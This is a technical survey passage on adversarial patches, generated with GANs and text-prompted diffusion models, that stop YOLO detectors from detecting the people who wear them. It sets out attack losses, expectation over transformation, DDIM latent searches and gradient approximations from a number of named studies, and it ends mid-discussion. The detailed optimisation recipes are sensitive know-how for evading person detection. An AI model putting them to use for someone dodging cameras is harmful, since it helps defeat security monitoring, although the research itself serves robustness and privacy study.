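# Adversarial patches generated with text-prompted diffusion models and alignment losses

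## Adversarial patches, object detectors and text-to-image diffusion models

An adversarial patch is a pattern, usually printed, that covers a limited area and causes a computer vision system to make mistakes about the object it is on or next to. In *Prompt-Guided Environmentally Consistent Adversarial Patch*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2024) printed a patch with a leaf-like green pattern across a long-sleeved shirt. Volunteers wore the shirt in a lobby, a hallway and a woodland, and on a lawn. In most of the video frames, the object detector YOLOv5 (a program that finds and labels things in images) failed to detect the person wearing it.

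A text-to-image diffusion model generated the first version of the pattern from the prompt "a picture full of leaf-like green colors". An optimisation procedure then searched the model's possible outputs for one that lowers the detector's scores for the wearer, while two penalties kept the result close to the first version.

Researchers give different reasons for making patches that hide people from detectors. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, made what they believed to be the first such patch and presented it as a warning about security systems. Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion to Confusion*, were the first to generate natural-looking patches for detectors with a diffusion model, and they say the purpose is to protect people from malicious monitoring.

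*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced the patch. Most earlier adversarial examples, inputs altered so that a neural network gives a wrong answer, changed every pixel of an image by an amount too small to notice. Brown and colleagues instead made a visible change confined to one region. Their sticker, laid on a table beside a banana, changed an image classifier's output from "banana" at 97% confidence to "toaster" at 99%. It was far more effective than a pasted picture of a real toaster, and it worked regardless of the background because they had optimised it over many images and positions.

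A patch can attack a detector in two ways. A hiding attack, such as the leaf-green shirt, stops the detector from reporting a real object, usually a person. An appearing attack makes the detector report an object that people do not see there.

### How a detector reports a person

An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a label and a score, whereas a classifier gives one label to the whole image. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first YOLO detector, part of the family that patch studies attack most often. The network processes the whole image in one pass and divides it into a 7 by 7 grid. For each cell, it predicts two boxes, each with two centre coordinates, a width, a height and a confidence score. It also predicts the probability of each of 20 classes, such as person, dog or car, given that the cell contains an object.

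During training, the target confidence is zero where there is no object. Otherwise, it is the intersection over union (IoU) of the predicted and true boxes, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Multiplying the confidence by the probability of a class, such as "person", gives the box's score for that class. The detector then discards boxes that score below a threshold and removes duplicates where several boxes surround the same object.

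YOLOv2, the version that Thys and colleagues attacked, has a finer grid, with cells 32 pixels wide and five boxes per cell. Each box has its own class scores and an objectness score, which is the probability that the box contains any object. An image of 416 × 416 pixels, the usual size in patch studies, therefore has 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 candidate boxes. The detector does not report a person if every box around them scores below the threshold.

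A hiding attack can minimise the objectness score, the person class score, or their product. Thys and colleagues tried all three on INRIA, a set of pedestrian photographs (614 for training, 288 for testing) that has become the standard test bed. With the detector's threshold set at 0.4, they measured what share of the people detected in the clean images were still detected after a patch was added. The share was 87% with a patch of random noise, 78% when the patch minimised the class score alone, 39% for the product and 26% for objectness alone. They also noticed that attacking the class score can make the detector report a different class. One patch made with the product came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector reported a teddy bear. Such a patch transfers less well to detectors whose training data has no teddy bears.

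Many later methods use the product all the same. The attack loss of Lin and colleagues, for example, is

$$L_{\text{attack}}=\max_j \; D^{\,j}_{\text{obj}}\, D^{\,j}_{\text{person}}$$

where $j$ runs over the candidate boxes, $D_{\text{obj}}$ is the objectness and $D_{\text{person}}$ the probability of the class "person". Only the highest-scoring box counts at any one step. As its score falls another box takes its place, so that over many steps the whole set comes down.

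### What the attack minimises

A patch that works in one photograph is of little interest. It has to work for different people, at different distances, in different light, and the general objective writes this in as an average:

$$P^{*}=\arg\min_{P}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,\phi}\Big[L_{\text{attack}}\big(M(x\odot\phi(P))\big)\Big]+\lambda\,L_{\text{look}}(P)$$

Here $P$ is the patch, $x$ is a training photograph, and $\phi$ is a random transformation such as a small rotation or a change of brightness. $\odot$ means pasting the transformed patch onto the person in the photograph, and $M$ is the detector. $L_{\text{look}}$ is the penalty a given method puts on the patch's appearance, and $\lambda$ is its weight. Each step of the optimisation draws a batch of photographs and transformations, runs the detector, and uses calculus to find how each pixel of the patch should change to lower the loss. The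 detector's weights stay fixed.

The averaging over $\phi$ is called expectation over transformation (EOT) and comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017). Adversarial images of the time often stopped working after a slight change of viewpoint, which some people took as a sign that physical systems were safe. Athalye and colleagues included changes of viewpoint in the optimisation. They 3D-printed a turtle with an optimised surface pattern, and a classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from various viewpoints and a turtle in only 2. A baseball optimised to be classified as an espresso succeeded less often, in 59 of 100 photographs.

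The random transformations are a guess at the conditions in which the camera will see the patch. Guesmi, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *DAP*, used rotations of up to 20 degrees either way, sizes from 0.25 to 1.25 times the original, contrast from 0.8 to 1.2, and small random shifts in brightness and noise. Because a shirt creases as its wearer moves, they also simulated creases by displacing the patch's pixels along a randomly chosen line. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the image, so more robust patches tend to be more noticeable.

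### Measuring an attack

In a white-box test, researchers try the patch on the detector they optimised it against, whose weights they could access. In a transfer test, they try it on a detector that played no part in the optimisation. Patches are often much less effective in transfer tests. For example, a patch that Guesmi and colleagues optimised against the small detector YOLOv3-tiny cut that detector's score to 6.54% but left YOLOv4's at 43.96%.

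Those percentages are average precision (AP), and a lower AP means a stronger attack. Precision is the share of boxes scoring above a threshold that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects those boxes find. Lowering the threshold traces a curve of precision against recall, and AP is the area under it. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over classes, so the two are the same for a test on people alone. In mAP50, a box counts as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5.

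Studies differ in which boxes they treat as ground truth. Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, followed Thys and colleagues in using the detector's own boxes on the clean images, which fixes the clean score at 100%. Li and colleagues instead report a clean score of 91.5 for YOLOv5 on the same photographs. A plain grey patch is a better baseline than the clean score, because any square on the chest hides part of the person. In the tests of Hu and colleagues, a grey patch alone lowered YOLOv2's score to 72.66%, so only a further drop should be credited to an adversarial patch.

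Attack success rates (ASR) can be hard to compare because papers define the term differently. For their printed shirt, Li and colleagues define ASR as the share of video frames in which the wearer evades detection. For the patch with an mAP of 6.54%, Guesmi and colleagues report a success rate of 93.46%, which is 100 minus the mAP. Unlike average precision, the share of frames depends on the threshold chosen for the detector. Average precision also falls when the detector's false alarms outrank its correct boxes, even if it still finds every person.

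### Making a patch look like something

Lin and colleagues explain why early patches were garish. A patch covers a small part of the scene, so its pixels must change a great deal to have the same effect as faint noise over a whole image. The early losses also did nothing to favour a recognisable picture. Thys and colleagues penalised their patch's appearance, but to suit printers and cameras, so the patch was smooth but still lurid. One term kept colours close to those a printer can reproduce, and another, total variation, penalised sharp jumps between neighbouring pixels.

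One remedy is to tie the pixels to an existing picture. Brown and colleagues had already pulled a patch towards a tie-dye pattern and found that it kept much of its power. The dynamic adversarial patch (DAP) of Guesmi and colleagues does this for person detectors. It starts from random pixels and minimises a weighted sum of an attack loss, a smoothness term and a similarity loss,

$$L_{\text{sim}}=-\left(\frac{\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}N_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}N_{ij}^2}}\right)^{2}$$

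where $N$ is a benign target image, such as a picture of an animal. The fraction is the cosine similarity between the two images, treated as long lists of pixel values. As a constraint it is fairly loose. Pixel values are never negative, so quite different images can have a high cosine similarity: on a scale from 0 to 1, a flat grey square already reaches about 0.89 against a photograph with mean brightness 0.5 and standard deviation 0.25. That may be part of why Li and colleagues find patches of this type visibly distorted beside the pictures they imitate.

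Another remedy is to choose a kind of design in which odd shapes are normal. Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023) chose camouflage in *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*. Their method, AdvCaT, fixes a small set of colours and scatters control points for each colour over the cloth. The nearer a pixel lies to a colour's points, the more likely it is to take that colour, which produces the irregular blotches of a military print. The Gumbel-softmax approximates the random choice of colour with a smooth function, so the optimiser can move the points by following gradients. They optimised the pattern on a 3D model of a person in a T-shirt and trousers, seen from many angles.

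A patch on the front of a shirt works only when the wearer faces the camera, and repeating it all over the clothing makes it conspicuous. Hu and colleagues observe that a dog's head on the chest of a T-shirt looks ordinary, but dogs' heads all over look weird. Camouflage can cover a whole outfit without looking odd, which was much of the reason for using it. *AdvTiles* (2026) continues in this direction by building full-body camouflage out of small learnable tiles, and reports an average success rate of 86.2% across several detectors.

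Li and colleagues object that AdvCaT depends on a fixed set of colours, which suits one environment but not another, and that its abrupt colour changes look unnatural. The first objection is weakened by the fact that the palette is an input, so a designer could choose a new one for each place. But the design would still be camouflage, which people might not want to wear in a hotel lobby, for example.

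The third approach, which leads directly to diffusion models, uses a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN contains a generator that turns a list of random numbers, the latent vector, into a picture. Hu and colleagues took generators already trained on large image collections and adjusted the latent vector instead of the pixels. Because every output comes from a network trained to produce realistic images, the search should stay among plausible pictures. Their method, NAP ("naturalistic adversarial patch"), mostly produced dogs because they set the generator BigGAN to that class.

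A generator can produce unrealistic images when its latent vector contains numbers much larger than those used in training. During training, each number is drawn from a standard normal distribution, so it seldom lies further than 3 from zero. NAP clips every number to the range from $-\tau$ to $\tau$. A larger $\tau$ allows stronger attacks but can make the patches less realistic. The default was 50, which permits vectors far outside the range used in training.

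Guesmi and colleagues measured the trade-off between naturalness and attack strength for a GAN method of this kind, using YOLOv3-tiny as the target. At $\tau=1$ the patches looked natural and reduced the detector's mAP to 23.43%. At $\tau=100$ they reduced it to 13.21% but looked unrealistic. Adding noise, rotation and creases to the optimisation weakened the attack, raising mAP to 29.82% at $\tau=1$ and 21.53% at $\tau=100$. They conclude that the latent space of a GAN is too limited to satisfy all the requirements at once. They were arguing for their own pixel-based method, and the generators they tested had not been trained on creased images, but the detector's mAP did rise when the optimisation had more requirements to meet.

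### How a latent diffusion model makes a picture

A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in steps. Training requires only ordinary images. The trainer mixes a known amount of random noise into each image, and the network learns to predict the noise from the mixture. To generate an image, one starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly. This process is slow on full-size images. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) reports that training the most powerful models of the day often took hundreds of GPU days. The paper moved the process into a compressed space, and the Stable Diffusion models used in patch research follow its design.

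**The text encoder** turns the prompt into a list of vectors $C$, one for each word or fragment of a word.

**The starting noise** $z_T$ is an array of random numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. It is the same size as the latent, the compressed array that represents the image. With a compression factor of 8, a 512 × 512 pixel image has a latent of 64 × 64 cells.

**The denoiser** $\epsilon_\theta$ is a network that takes the current latent $z_t$, the step number $t$ and the prompt vectors, and predicts the noise in the latent. The prompt enters through cross-attention layers, which compute

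$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The queries $Q$ come from the latent, with one row per position. The keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the prompt, with one row per word, and $d$ is the length of a key. The product $QK^{\top}$ gives a score for each pair of position and word, and the softmax turns each position's scores into positive weights that add up to one. These weights form the cross-attention map. For the leaf prompt, the map contains the weights of "leaf-like", "green" and the other words at each position in the latent. The values are then summed using these weights, and the result feeds into the prediction.

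**The sampler** uses the predicted noise to move the latent one step towards a clean one. The patch methods of Lin and colleagues and of Li and colleagues use denoising diffusion implicit models (DDIM), from Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*. With $e_t$ as shorthand for the denoiser's prediction $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,C)$, the deterministic form of the step first estimates the finished latent and then moves towards it:

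$$\hat z_0=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;e_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

$$z_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;e_t$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ measures how much of the clean signal is left at step $t$, and it rises from near 0 at the start of generation to near 1 at the end. Song and colleagues write it as $\alpha_t$, a symbol that most later papers use for something else. The estimate $\hat z_0$ is the noisy latent with the predicted noise removed and the scale restored. The last term of the second formula adds back less of the same predicted noise, to match the noise level expected at the next step.

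The general formula also adds fresh random noise at every step, and the deterministic form sets that noise to zero. For a given prompt, the picture is then a fixed function of the starting noise $z_T$, so a gradient from the detector can in principle travel back through every step to $z_T$. The deterministic form also lets the sampler skip most of the steps the model trained on. Song and colleagues got high-quality images 10 to 50 times faster than with the older procedure, and Li and colleagues use 7 steps. Using fewer steps saves a great deal of computing because the gradient must pass through a full run of the denoiser at each step.

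**Guidance** strengthens the hold of the prompt. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, dropped the label at random during training, so that one network could predict the noise both with and without it. During generation the denoiser runs both ways at each step, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)+s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,C)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big)$$

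with $\varnothing$ for the empty prompt. At $s=1$ the prompt has its ordinary effect. Larger values give pictures that fit it more closely and resemble one another more. Li and colleagues use 7.5. (Ho and Salimans write the same rule with a weight $w=s-1$, so their $w$ would be 6.5.)

An earlier method, classifier guidance, steered the image with the gradient of a separate classifier. Ho and Salimans worried that this gradient could raise the classifier's score as an adversarial attack does, without improving the image. Makers of diffusion-based patches deliberately use a detector's gradient to attack the detector.

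**The decoder** turns the finished latent $z_0$ into pixels in a single pass.

### Natural, or in keeping with the scene

Text-to-image diffusion models looked like a better place to search for patches than GANs. GANs are prone to mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few of the kinds of image in its training data. Rombach and colleagues note that diffusion models do not have this problem and can handle far more varied images. This variety attracted Lin and colleagues because having more good images to choose from raises the chance that one of them also defeats the detector. Text-to-image models also accept any description as a prompt, and changing it requires no new training, whereas BigGAN offers only a list of classes, such as "dog".

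Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, identify six ways that attacks use diffusion models, one of which is searching the latent of a frozen model. Their catalogue of fifty papers has headings for text models, image classifiers, vision-language models and defences, but none for object detectors, which suggests that research in this area is still limited.

When attackers can choose any prompt, they also have to decide what the patch should show, a question that rarely came up when every patch was a dog. Naturalness is how much a patch looks like an ordinary picture or design. Environmental consistency, a term from Li and colleagues, is how well it matches the scene around it. An undistorted photograph of a poodle is natural but conspicuous on a person in a forest. A square of mottled green may not look like a picture of anything, but it can go unnoticed among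 trees, though it would stand out in a white hallway. A study that asks people whether a patch looks realistic therefore does not measure whether they would notice it in a given place.

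## Searching a diffusion model for a patch that fools a detector

With the deterministic sampler, a picture depends on the starting noise, the prompt's vectors, the vectors of the empty prompt used in guidance, and the network's weights. To find an adversarial patch, one changes some of these, or a latent partway through denoising, until the decoded picture lowers the detector's scores.

Researchers usually leave the weights and the prompt unchanged. *SCA* (2024), which presents a related attack on image classifiers, argues against altering the prompt's vectors because they carry much of the picture's meaning. It adds that gradient methods struggle to find smooth and varied changes to these vectors because text is discrete.

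The methods differ in what they change during the search. DM-NAP (Lin and colleagues) changes the finished patch and passes it through the model again in every round. PG-ECAP (Li and colleagues) changes the starting noise. *BadPatch* (Wang, Ma and Jiang, 2024) changes a latent halfway through denoising. *AdvLogo* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2024) changes the empty prompt's vectors and the latent at the last timestep, $T$, which is where denoising begins because timesteps count down during generation. Alotaibi and Ahmed also list an attack that changes the latent at every step, but it alters the whole photograph instead of a patch.

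| Method | What the search changes | Denoising steps | What holds the picture in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| DM-NAP | The clean patch | 3 | Fresh noise, then denoising with the prompt, in every round |
| PG-ECAP | The starting noise | 7 | Two alignment losses |
| BadPatch | The latent at $T/2$ | 25 | A limit of 0.5 on the change to each number |
| AdvLogo | The latent at $T$, as frequencies, and the empty prompt's vectors | 20 | A limit of 30 on the change to each frequency component |

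### DM-NAP: adding noise and removing it again

Lin and colleagues begin with a picture that the model generates from a prompt such as "A high quality photo of a Pomeranian, clean background". They prefer a generated picture to a photograph because it fits the prompt better, and because the model may not represent an arbitrary photograph well. Each round of the search then has four steps:

1. Mix the current patch with fresh random noise, up to the level of timestep 500 out of 1,000.
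2. Denoise the mixture with the original prompt, running the denoiser at timesteps 500, 334 and 168.
3. Randomly vary the light, contrast and noise of the result, and paste it onto the people that the detector finds in a batch of training photographs.
4. Run the detector, compute the loss, and use its gradient to update the patch that went into step 1.

The loss is an average over the $N$ photographs in the batch (usually eight), plus a smoothness term:

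$$\min_P\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L_{\text{attack}}(x_i,P')+0.1\sum_{u,v}\sqrt{(p_{u+1,v}-p_{u,v})^2+(p_{u,v+1}-p_{u,v})^2}$$

Here $P$ is the patch before noise is added, $P'$ is the denoised version that the detector processes, $x_i$ is a photograph and $p_{u,v}$ is a pixel of $P'$. $L_{\text{attack}}$ is the highest-scoring-box loss from earlier, and the sum on the right is the total variation penalty.

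Earlier methods lacked steps 1 and 2 and pasted the current patch straight onto the photographs. According to Lin and colleagues, the fresh noise gives the search more directions to try, while denoising with the same prompt preserves the subject. With noise below about $0.3T$, there was too little randomness, and the patches resembled those of the GAN method NAP. Above about $0.7T$, the gradients vanished and training took longer. The pictures still looked good, but they did not reflect the attack objective and lost their original subject. Lin and colleagues recommend a range of $0.4T$ to $0.6T$.

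The mixing formula helps to explain this range. With $z$ as the random noise, the mixture is

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,P+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;z$$

so $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ is the weight of the old patch in the new one. In Stable Diffusion's standard noise schedule, that weight is about 0.77 at $0.3T$, 0.53 at $0.5T$, 0.29 at $0.7T$ and only 0.07 at $T$. The gradient that reaches $P$ carries the same factor. At high noise levels, the denoiser generates a nearly new picture each round, and changing $P$ has almost no effect on it.

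The number of denoising steps had little visible effect on the patches, but removing the prompt visibly changed them. Lin and colleagues made one patch for the small detector YOLOv4-tiny with a dog prompt throughout, and another for which they dropped the prompt after generating the first picture. The detector's mAP was 8.45% with the first patch and 8.21% with the second, so the attacks were about equally strong, but the second patch no longer looked natural. This comparison covers only two patches, but it suggests that adding and removing noise is not enough to keep a picture natural without a prompt.

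### The memory cost of the gradient

Three denoising steps are very few for a diffusion model, and the main reason for using so few is memory. Calculating a gradient through a network requires the intermediate results of its forward pass. A denoising chain runs the same large network repeatedly, so, as *Learning Fast Samplers for Diffusion Models by Differentiating Through Sample Quality* (2022) points out, the memory needed grows in proportion to the number of steps. In an appendix to a later version of their paper, Lin and colleagues estimate the requirement for Stable Diffusion at half precision as

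$$\text{memory}\approx(4.1\,N_{\text{steps}}+6.2)\ \text{GB}$$

Three steps need 18.5 GB of memory, which fits on the 24 GB graphics card they used, but five steps do not. By the same formula, PG-ECAP's seven steps would need about 35 GB. BadPatch's 25 steps would need about 109 GB, which exceeds the memory of the A100 card that Wang and colleagues used.

One way around this is to store only the latents and recompute each step's intermediate results when the gradient reaches that step, as *Learning Fast Samplers* does. This requires running the denoiser again at every step.

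Another is the adjoint method. It treats the denoising chain as the approximate solution of a differential equation $dx/dt=f(x,t)$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the latent at time $t$, written $a_t$, then obeys an equation of its own:

$$\frac{da_t}{dt}=-a_t\,\frac{\partial f(x_t,t)}{\partial x_t}$$

Solving this equation from the finished picture back to the noisy latent gives the gradient using the same amount of memory however many steps the chain has. *AdjointDPM* (2023) uses this method to find gradients with respect to a diffusion model's starting noise, weights or conditioning. The solution is approximate, though, and *Towards Accurate Guided Diffusion Sampling through Symplectic Adjoint Method* (2023) reports that numerical errors affect the plain method and proposes a more accurate solver.

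Lin and colleagues adopted the adjoint method in their later version, which updates the half-noised latent directly. It reduced memory to 2.9 GB for the denoising and 5.0 GB for the detector stage with 16 photographs, but processed only about one photograph per second. Because the patch is the same in every photograph, they could first sum the detector's gradients with respect to the patch over all 614 training photographs, then go back through the denoiser just once. This raised the speed to about 31 photographs per second, but the latent now changes once per pass through the data instead of once per batch.

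### BadPatch: starting from a chosen picture

In BadPatch, the attacker supplies a picture to imitate and a captioning model writes the prompt for it. The search needs a latent from which the diffusion model would generate that picture, so Wang and colleagues first have to run the sampler backwards. They use the DDIM step in reverse:

$$z_{t+1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\;\hat z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\;e_t$$

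with $e_t$ and $\hat z_0$ as in the ordinary step. The reversal is close to exact if the steps are small, because the denoiser's predictions at neighbouring steps are then nearly the same.

Guidance complicates this. As *Stylistic Attribute Control in Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) explains, the guidance scale amplifies the small errors of the inversion, and the sampler ends up somewhere other than the original picture. Mokady, Hertz and colleagues (2023), in *Null-text Inversion for Editing Real Images using Guided Diffusion Models*, solved the problem for image editing, and Wang and colleagues use their solution. They invert the picture with a guidance scale of 1, which has no amplifying effect, and record the latents $z^*_t$ along the way. They then generate the picture again with the usual scale of 7.5. At each step they tune the empty prompt's vectors $\varnothing_t$ so that the sampler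 lands on the recorded latent:

$$\min_{\varnothing_t}\;\big\|z^*_{t-1}-z_{t-1}(\bar z_t,\varnothing_t,C)\big\|_2^2$$

$\bar z_t$ is the latent from the previous step, and $C$ is the prompt's vectors, which stay fixed. The result is a set of empty-prompt vectors, one for each step, that let the model reproduce the picture almost perfectly.

*Negative-prompt Inversion* (2023) argues that the prompt's own vectors closely approximate those tuned by null-text inversion. If $\varnothing_t$ equals $C$, the two predictions in the guidance formula are identical, so their difference is zero and the guidance scale has no effect. Null-text inversion therefore seems to reproduce the picture largely by switching the guidance off. If this also holds in BadPatch, the prompt influences the patch about as much as it would without guidance, despite the nominal scale of 7.5, and most of the resemblance to the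 original comes from the latent and the limit on changing it.

The attack adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the latent at the halfway point. For each update, the algorithm denoises the perturbed latent in 25 steps, decodes it into a patch, and pastes the patch onto the people in a batch of 32 photographs. The Adam optimiser then uses the gradient to adjust $\delta$, and the algorithm clips each value in $\delta$ to between $-0.5$ and $0.5$. Training lasts for up to 200 passes through the photographs.

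Wang and colleagues can also make patches that are not square. They replace the background of the chosen picture with a plain colour before the inversion, and use a mask to stop the updates from changing anything outside the subject. Without the mask, the subject's details became visibly distorted.

They also replaced the usual attack loss, which reduces only the highest-scoring box in each photograph. That box may belong to someone without a patch, for instance because the dataset's labels missed that person, and then the update does little to improve the patch. Their IoU-Detection loss averages over every box that overlaps a labelled person:

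$$L_{\text{IoU}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{M_i}\sum_{k\in S_i}D^{\,k}_{\text{obj}}\,D^{\,k}_{\text{person}}$$

$S_i$ is the set of predicted boxes in photograph $i$ whose IoU with some labelled person exceeds a threshold, and $M_i$ is the number of boxes in $S_i$. In their comparison, training was steadier with this loss and the patch became effective sooner.

### Dropping the denoiser's gradient

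Wang and colleagues leave the denoiser out of the gradient so that the 25 steps fit into memory. The method comes from earlier attacks on image classifiers, where it is called the skip gradient. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for evaluating such attacks with human judges, describes it as approximating the gradient of the whole denoising process.

A short derivation shows how drastic the approximation is. The DDIM step can be rewritten as a multiple of the current latent plus a multiple of the predicted noise:

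$$z_{t-1}=\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}{\bar\alpha_t}}\;z_t+b_t\,e_t,\qquad b_t=\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}-\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_{t-1}(1-\bar\alpha_t)}{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Its exact derivative has two parts, with $I$ as the identity matrix:

$$\frac{\partial z_{t-1}}{\partial z_t}=\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}{\bar\alpha_t}}\;I+b_t\,\frac{\partial e_t}{\partial z_t}$$

Only the second part requires a gradient through the denoiser, and the approximation sets it to zero. What remains of each step is a single number. Multiplying these numbers along the path makes every $\bar\alpha$ cancel except the first and the last:

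$$\prod_{t=1}^{T/2}\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}{\bar\alpha_t}}=\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_0}{\bar\alpha_{T/2}}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{T/2}}}$$

since $\bar\alpha_0=1$. Therefore

$$\nabla_{z_{T/2}}L\;\approx\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{T/2}}}\;\nabla_{z_0}L$$

The approximate gradient at the halfway latent is the gradient at the finished latent multiplied by a constant, which is about 1.9 in Stable Diffusion's standard schedule. The constant hardly matters because Adam divides each gradient by a running average of its size. In effect, BadPatch computes the change Adam would make to the finished latent and applies it to the halfway latent. The number of denoising steps doesn't affect the gradient's direction.

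The denoiser still affects the search through the forward pass. After each update it turns the altered latent into a new picture, and the next gradient comes from that picture. An update helps only if enough of the change survives the denoising. Let $g$ be the gradient at the finished latent and $J$ the true derivative of the finished latent with respect to the halfway one. Moving the halfway latent by a small step $-\eta g$ changes the loss by approximately $-\eta\,g^{\top}Jg$, so the loss falls only if $g^{\top}Jg$ is positive. If the denoiser removes most of the change as though it were noise, the step has little effect. This can't be detected from the approximation itself, but BadPatch's falling training loss shows that enough of the change usually survives.

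Miao and colleagues make a milder approximation in AdvLogo. They keep the denoiser's gradient at the first of their 20 steps and treat the later noise predictions as constants, which gives

$$\nabla_{z_T}L\approx\nabla_{z_0}L\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}}\,I+\frac{b_T}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{T-1}}}\,\frac{\partial e_T}{\partial z_T}\right)$$

This needs the intermediate results of only one step. It is also the only way to get a gradient for the empty prompt's vectors, which affect the picture solely through the denoiser. (The noise coefficient in their printed formula is the square root of a negative number, but the denoising procedure they list is correct.)

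Dou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Look One Step*, studied the same one-step approximation for diffusion models in general. Computing one gradient for the starting noise of a latent diffusion model took 1.9 seconds and 10.3 GB of memory, compared with 17.1 seconds and 15.9 GB for AdjointDPM. They also tested the approximation as an attack, altering the starting noise of generated pictures until an image classifier mislabelled them. The one-step gradient succeeded on 96% of the pictures, compared with a little over half for AdjointDPM and for another method that goes through every step, and it changed the pictures less.

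Surprisingly, an approximate gradient beat a fuller one. Dou and colleagues suspect that long chains make gradients explode, and the gradients they measured for the network's weights did grow sharply with the number of steps. Their attack used plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1, which handles exploding gradients poorly, so an optimiser such as Adam might have narrowed the gap.

They also prove a limit on the error. It relies on a way of rewriting denoising as repeated updates to all the latents at once, where each round shrinks any remaining error by at least a factor $\lambda<1$. If the gradient of the loss is never larger than $\rho$, the error of the one-step gradient is at most

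$$\frac{\lambda^2\rho}{1-\lambda}$$

For $\lambda=0.5$ this is half of $\rho$, but for $\lambda=0.9$ it is about eight times $\rho$, too large to be a useful guarantee. They infer that $\lambda$ is small because such updates settle within a few rounds in practice. These results support AdvLogo's approximation more than BadPatch's, which also drops the first step's gradient.

### AdvLogo: changing frequencies and the empty prompt

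Miao and colleagues hypothesise that the pictures matching any description include some that detectors fail on. For example, some pictures that people recognise as dogs would stop a detector from finding the person wearing them. An ordinary dog picture and an adversarial one look quite different, and no small change turns one into the other. Heavy noise makes the two nearly alike, so they make the change while the picture is noisy and then let the denoiser produce a clean dog from the result.

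Their attack loss is the average squared confidence of all the detected boxes, so every box counts but high-scoring boxes count more. They apply the gradient to the latent's Fourier transform, which describes the latent as a sum of waves of different frequencies, rather than to the latent itself. Each update moves every frequency component by a fixed 0.2 in the direction that lowers the loss, and the total change to its real and imaginary parts cannot exceed 30. An inverse transform then recovers the latent.

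They argue that this disturbs the distribution of the latent less, because each frequency component depends on all of the latent's cells. That cannot fully explain the difference, because a Fourier transform only rotates the coordinates, up to a constant, and ordinary gradient descent would follow the same path in either set of coordinates. The difference must come from the fixed-size moves and the limit, which both treat each coordinate separately. Random noise has about the same strength at every frequency, and equal moves at every frequency preserve this, whereas equal moves in every cell of the latent can build up broad patterns that random noise would almost never contain. This is probably why their patches look better when they change the frequencies, although the evidence for the improvement is a set of side-by-side pictures.

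The effect of the empty prompt's vectors is easier to measure. Miao and colleagues made dog patches against YOLOv2 and tested them on that detector and six others:

| What the search changed | mAP on YOLOv2 | Average mAP on six other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.52 | 73.92 |
| Empty prompt's vectors | 61.40 | 71.70 |
| Latent | 39.82 | 55.42 |
| Both | 37.60 | 44.13 |

Changing the empty prompt's vectors alone did little. Changing them along with the latent lowered the score on YOLOv2 by only about 2 points more than changing the latent alone, but lowered the average on the other detectors by about 11 more. The guidance formula subtracts $s-1$ times the empty prompt's prediction, so at the common scale of $s = 7.5$, any change in that prediction has 6.5 times the effect, in the opposite direction. This explains why a small change to the vectors can matter, but not why the benefit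 appears mostly in transfer tests, which Miao and colleagues do not explain either.

### Why the search drifts, and how far to let it go

Like the GAN in NAP, a diffusion model produces natural images only while its latents resemble those from training, and the attack loss does not preserve that resemblance.

The starting noise normally falls within a narrow range. A 512 × 512 picture in Stable Diffusion has a latent of 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers. A random noise vector of that size almost always has a length close to $\sqrt{16384}=128$, and its numbers form no pattern. A detector's gradient pushes many of them in a coordinated way. With a learning rate of 0.005, as in PG-ECAP, Adam moves each number by up to about 0.005 per update, so 600 updates in one direction can move a number from 0 to about 3, the edge of its usual range. The denoiser may no longer produce a natural picture from such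 a latent.

A patch can also drift from its prompt while remaining a plausible picture. When Li and colleagues changed the starting noise without constraint, their leaf-green pattern gradually stopped matching its description. The starting noise affects every later latent, and therefore every cross-attention map. Li and colleagues use alignment losses to penalise this drift.

Wang and colleagues had the same problem with a full path of 50 steps. Their patches stopped depicting their subject during the search because small changes to the starting noise grew into large changes by the end of the path. They compared paths of different lengths by attack success and by how well the patch matched a written description of the original picture, which they scored with CLIP, a model that compares images with text. Starting halfway, with 25 steps left, gave a high success rate and a closer match to the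 description.

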